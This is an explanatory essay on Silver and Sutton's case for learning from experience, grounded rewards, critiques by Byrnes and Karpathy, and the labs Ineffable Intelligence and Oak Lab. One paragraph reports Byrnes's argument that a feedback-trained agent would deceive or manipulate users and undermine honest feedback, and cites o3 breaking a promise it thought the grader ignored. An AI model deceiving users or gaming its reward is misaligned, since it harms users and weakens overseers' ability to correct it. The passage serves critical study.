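In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that imitating human data will soon reach its limits. They expect it to produce competence at many tasks but not superhuman ability in important fields, because the data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that have yet to be discovered. They also say that most of the useful human data has already been used for training or soon will be. A model that produces its own data through interaction doesn't have this limit, since the data can become more demanding as the model improves.

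Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another hundred million through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combines human data with experience, so new discoveries by systems that do the same would support their argument about imitation, but would provide much less evidence about whether an agent could manage without the human data.

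Silver and Sutton propose four changes to how AI systems learn:

- An agent should live in one continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It should act on the world through sensors, instruments and computer programs as well as through dialogue.
- Its rewards should come from measured results, such as exam marks or the strength of a new material, instead of an expert's opinion of its plan.
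- It should plan by predicting the consequences of its own actions, and it need not reason in human language.

The third change is the most important for survival rewards. When a person judges an action before seeing its results, the agent gets no reward for a good idea that the person fails to recognise. Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from what actually happens. Staying alive is a grounded reward, and their long list of possible signals includes hunger and energy consumption.

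But they don't recommend choosing one such signal and leaving the agent to it. They repeat the argument that a single reward, pursued well enough, might produce broad intelligence, and then point out that an agent of this kind does not seem suitable for a general-purpose assistant, which has to do what its users want. They suggest a reward function that changes with the user's goal. If a user wants to become fitter, it could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it could use exam results. Their proposal amounts to two nested problems:

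$$\max_{w} \; F(\pi_w) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_w = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r_w(t)\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the settings of the reward function, $r_w(t)$ is the reward it gives at step $t$, and $\pi_w$ is the policy with the highest expected return under those settings. $F$ is the user's feedback on how that policy behaves. Suppose the people on the forager's island want a wall and set the reward to the height of a pile of stones. If the forager builds a tall pile that soon collapses, the people complain, and the settings change to reward piles still standing a week later.

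The structure matches Singh, Lewis and Barto's separation of evaluation from learning, with the user's satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness. It lets the system receive new goals, which the forager could not do. But it gives up the most striking part of the original idea, that a variety of goals could arise from one simple need, because the variety now comes from users. Silver and Sutton note that one could still treat the user's feedback as a single overall reward. That is formally correct, but satisfying people who keep asking for different things is a much richer goal than staying fed.

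Steven Byrnes criticises this scheme in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that an agent trained this way would have reason to deceive or manipulate its users whenever that produced better feedback than helping them. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' tests did something similar when it broke a promise it believed the grader did not value. Silver and Sutton anticipate the objection and argue that people could correct a bad reward function gradually as they notice problems. They acknowledge that this offers no guarantee, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Gradual correction also depends on honest feedback, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to undermine that.

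Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, questions the comparison with animals in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, which is too soon to have learned how from its own rewards. Karpathy regards pretraining on human text as a crude substitute for the evolution that prepared the zebra. On this view, combining pretraining with experience makes sense, and an agent that starts from nothing is attempting something no animal does. Silver and colleagues had made the same point about the gazelle, so they and Karpathy disagree about where the starting knowledge should come from.

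Experience in the real world is also slow. AlphaZero learned chess from about 44 million games. At an hour each, played one after another, they would have taken about 5,000 years. An agent that has to wait weeks to see whether someone's fitness improves can't learn the way AlphaZero did. It needs either a fast simulation of the world or a way to learn far more from each experience.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

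Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue these ideas, and their approaches differ on this point.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London. Its investors Huang and Lin say it is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own actions, in "a world built to teach it". They summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which allows a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of learning. The company's plan is therefore the closest any well-funded laboratory has come to testing whether reward alone is enough, though Huang and Lin don't say what the reward will be.

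Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). It was the largest first funding round in European history. Nvidia, Google and Sequoia took part, and the state-owned British Business Bank contributed $20 million. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Three of the six senior people who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that played StarCraft II. Huang and Lin base their case for the superlearner on DeepMind's earlier programs and offer no experiments from Ineffable.

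Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's view that deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (BetaKit, 2026). The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. In November, Javed announced a funding round led by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, but Cole could not find out the amount (*Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, 2026).

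Oak Lab's founders accept the big world hypothesis, so they doubt that any simulator can be complex enough. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Ineffable's superlearner depends on a world that its designers build. If Sutton and Javed are right, its abilities will stop growing once it has learned what that world contains. But if a simulator can be complex enough, the superlearner could gain experience thousands of times faster than an agent that has to learn in real time.

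*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS 2025, outlines how an agent might develop varied abilities from one reward. The agent constructs a new feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, and learns a skill for doing so. It then learns to predict what the skill will achieve and uses these predictions to plan. For example, the forager might notice that it loses less energy out of the wind and set itself the task of finding shelter. It might then learn to pile up stones as a windbreak, and reuse the skill when it needs a barrier against predators.

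This answers the problem of single goals more specifically than *Reward is enough* did. An agent that kept inventing subtasks would practise achieving many different goals, the condition from which Richens and colleagues derive a world model. Whether its skills would be general depends on which subtasks it chose. If it kept only those that soon improved its chances of survival, it might never learn to stack stones.

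Another part of the design gives every connection in the network its own step size, which sets how much an error changes that connection. Constantin reports an early result in which NetworkIDBD, an Oak Lab algorithm of this kind, found a real pattern in data where stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, was overwhelmed by noise. To see why separate step sizes can help, suppose the forager predicts its next meal from a weighted sum of 1,000 independent signals of equal strength, of which only ten matter. If every weight has a step size of 0.001, the useless signals keep disturbing the prediction, and its average squared error settles at about twice the unavoidable minimum. If the step sizes for the 990 useless signals shrink to zero, the error settles about 0.5 per cent above the minimum.

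This would be an advantage for an agent that learns from a single stream and can't average out its mistakes over stored data. But the result concerns how efficiently a network finds a pattern, and doesn't yet involve an agent that looks after itself or takes on new tasks.

### Why this record can't show that reward alone would fail

Developers tried both pretraining and learning purely from experience, and pretraining won, but they did not try the two on equal terms. Silver and Sutton say that most of the field gave up learning purely from experience once language models proved so much more general. After that, pretrained models received most of the money, computing power and researchers. Nobody has spent a comparable amount on an agent that starts from nothing in a world as rich as the argument requires, and AlphaZero's successes came in worlds far simpler than that.

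The best systems of 2026 combine human data with reinforcement learning. We would expect this if learning from reward alone in a rich world could never work, but also if it would work and needed a thousand times more computation than anyone has given it. The way these systems were built therefore can't help us decide between the two possibilities.

This history counts against the idea that reward alone leads to general intelligence quickly and with little computing power. Researchers spent decades training agents on games, sometimes with enormous amounts of computing power, and produced superhuman players that could do nothing else. They turned to human data partly because of that experience. Companies also have little reason to make their models rediscover language when they can train them on billions of pages of text, so commercial systems will probably continue to start from human data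 even if general intelligence doesn't require it.

Ineffable could provide better evidence, but only success would be easy to interpret. If its superlearner failed, its supporters could blame the simulated world, the algorithm or insufficient computing power. If it learned language and science without any human data, reward alone would have been enough in at least one case. Researchers would then have to find out how much of the achievement came from the people who designed its lessons, since they may have built much of what it learned into the simulated world.
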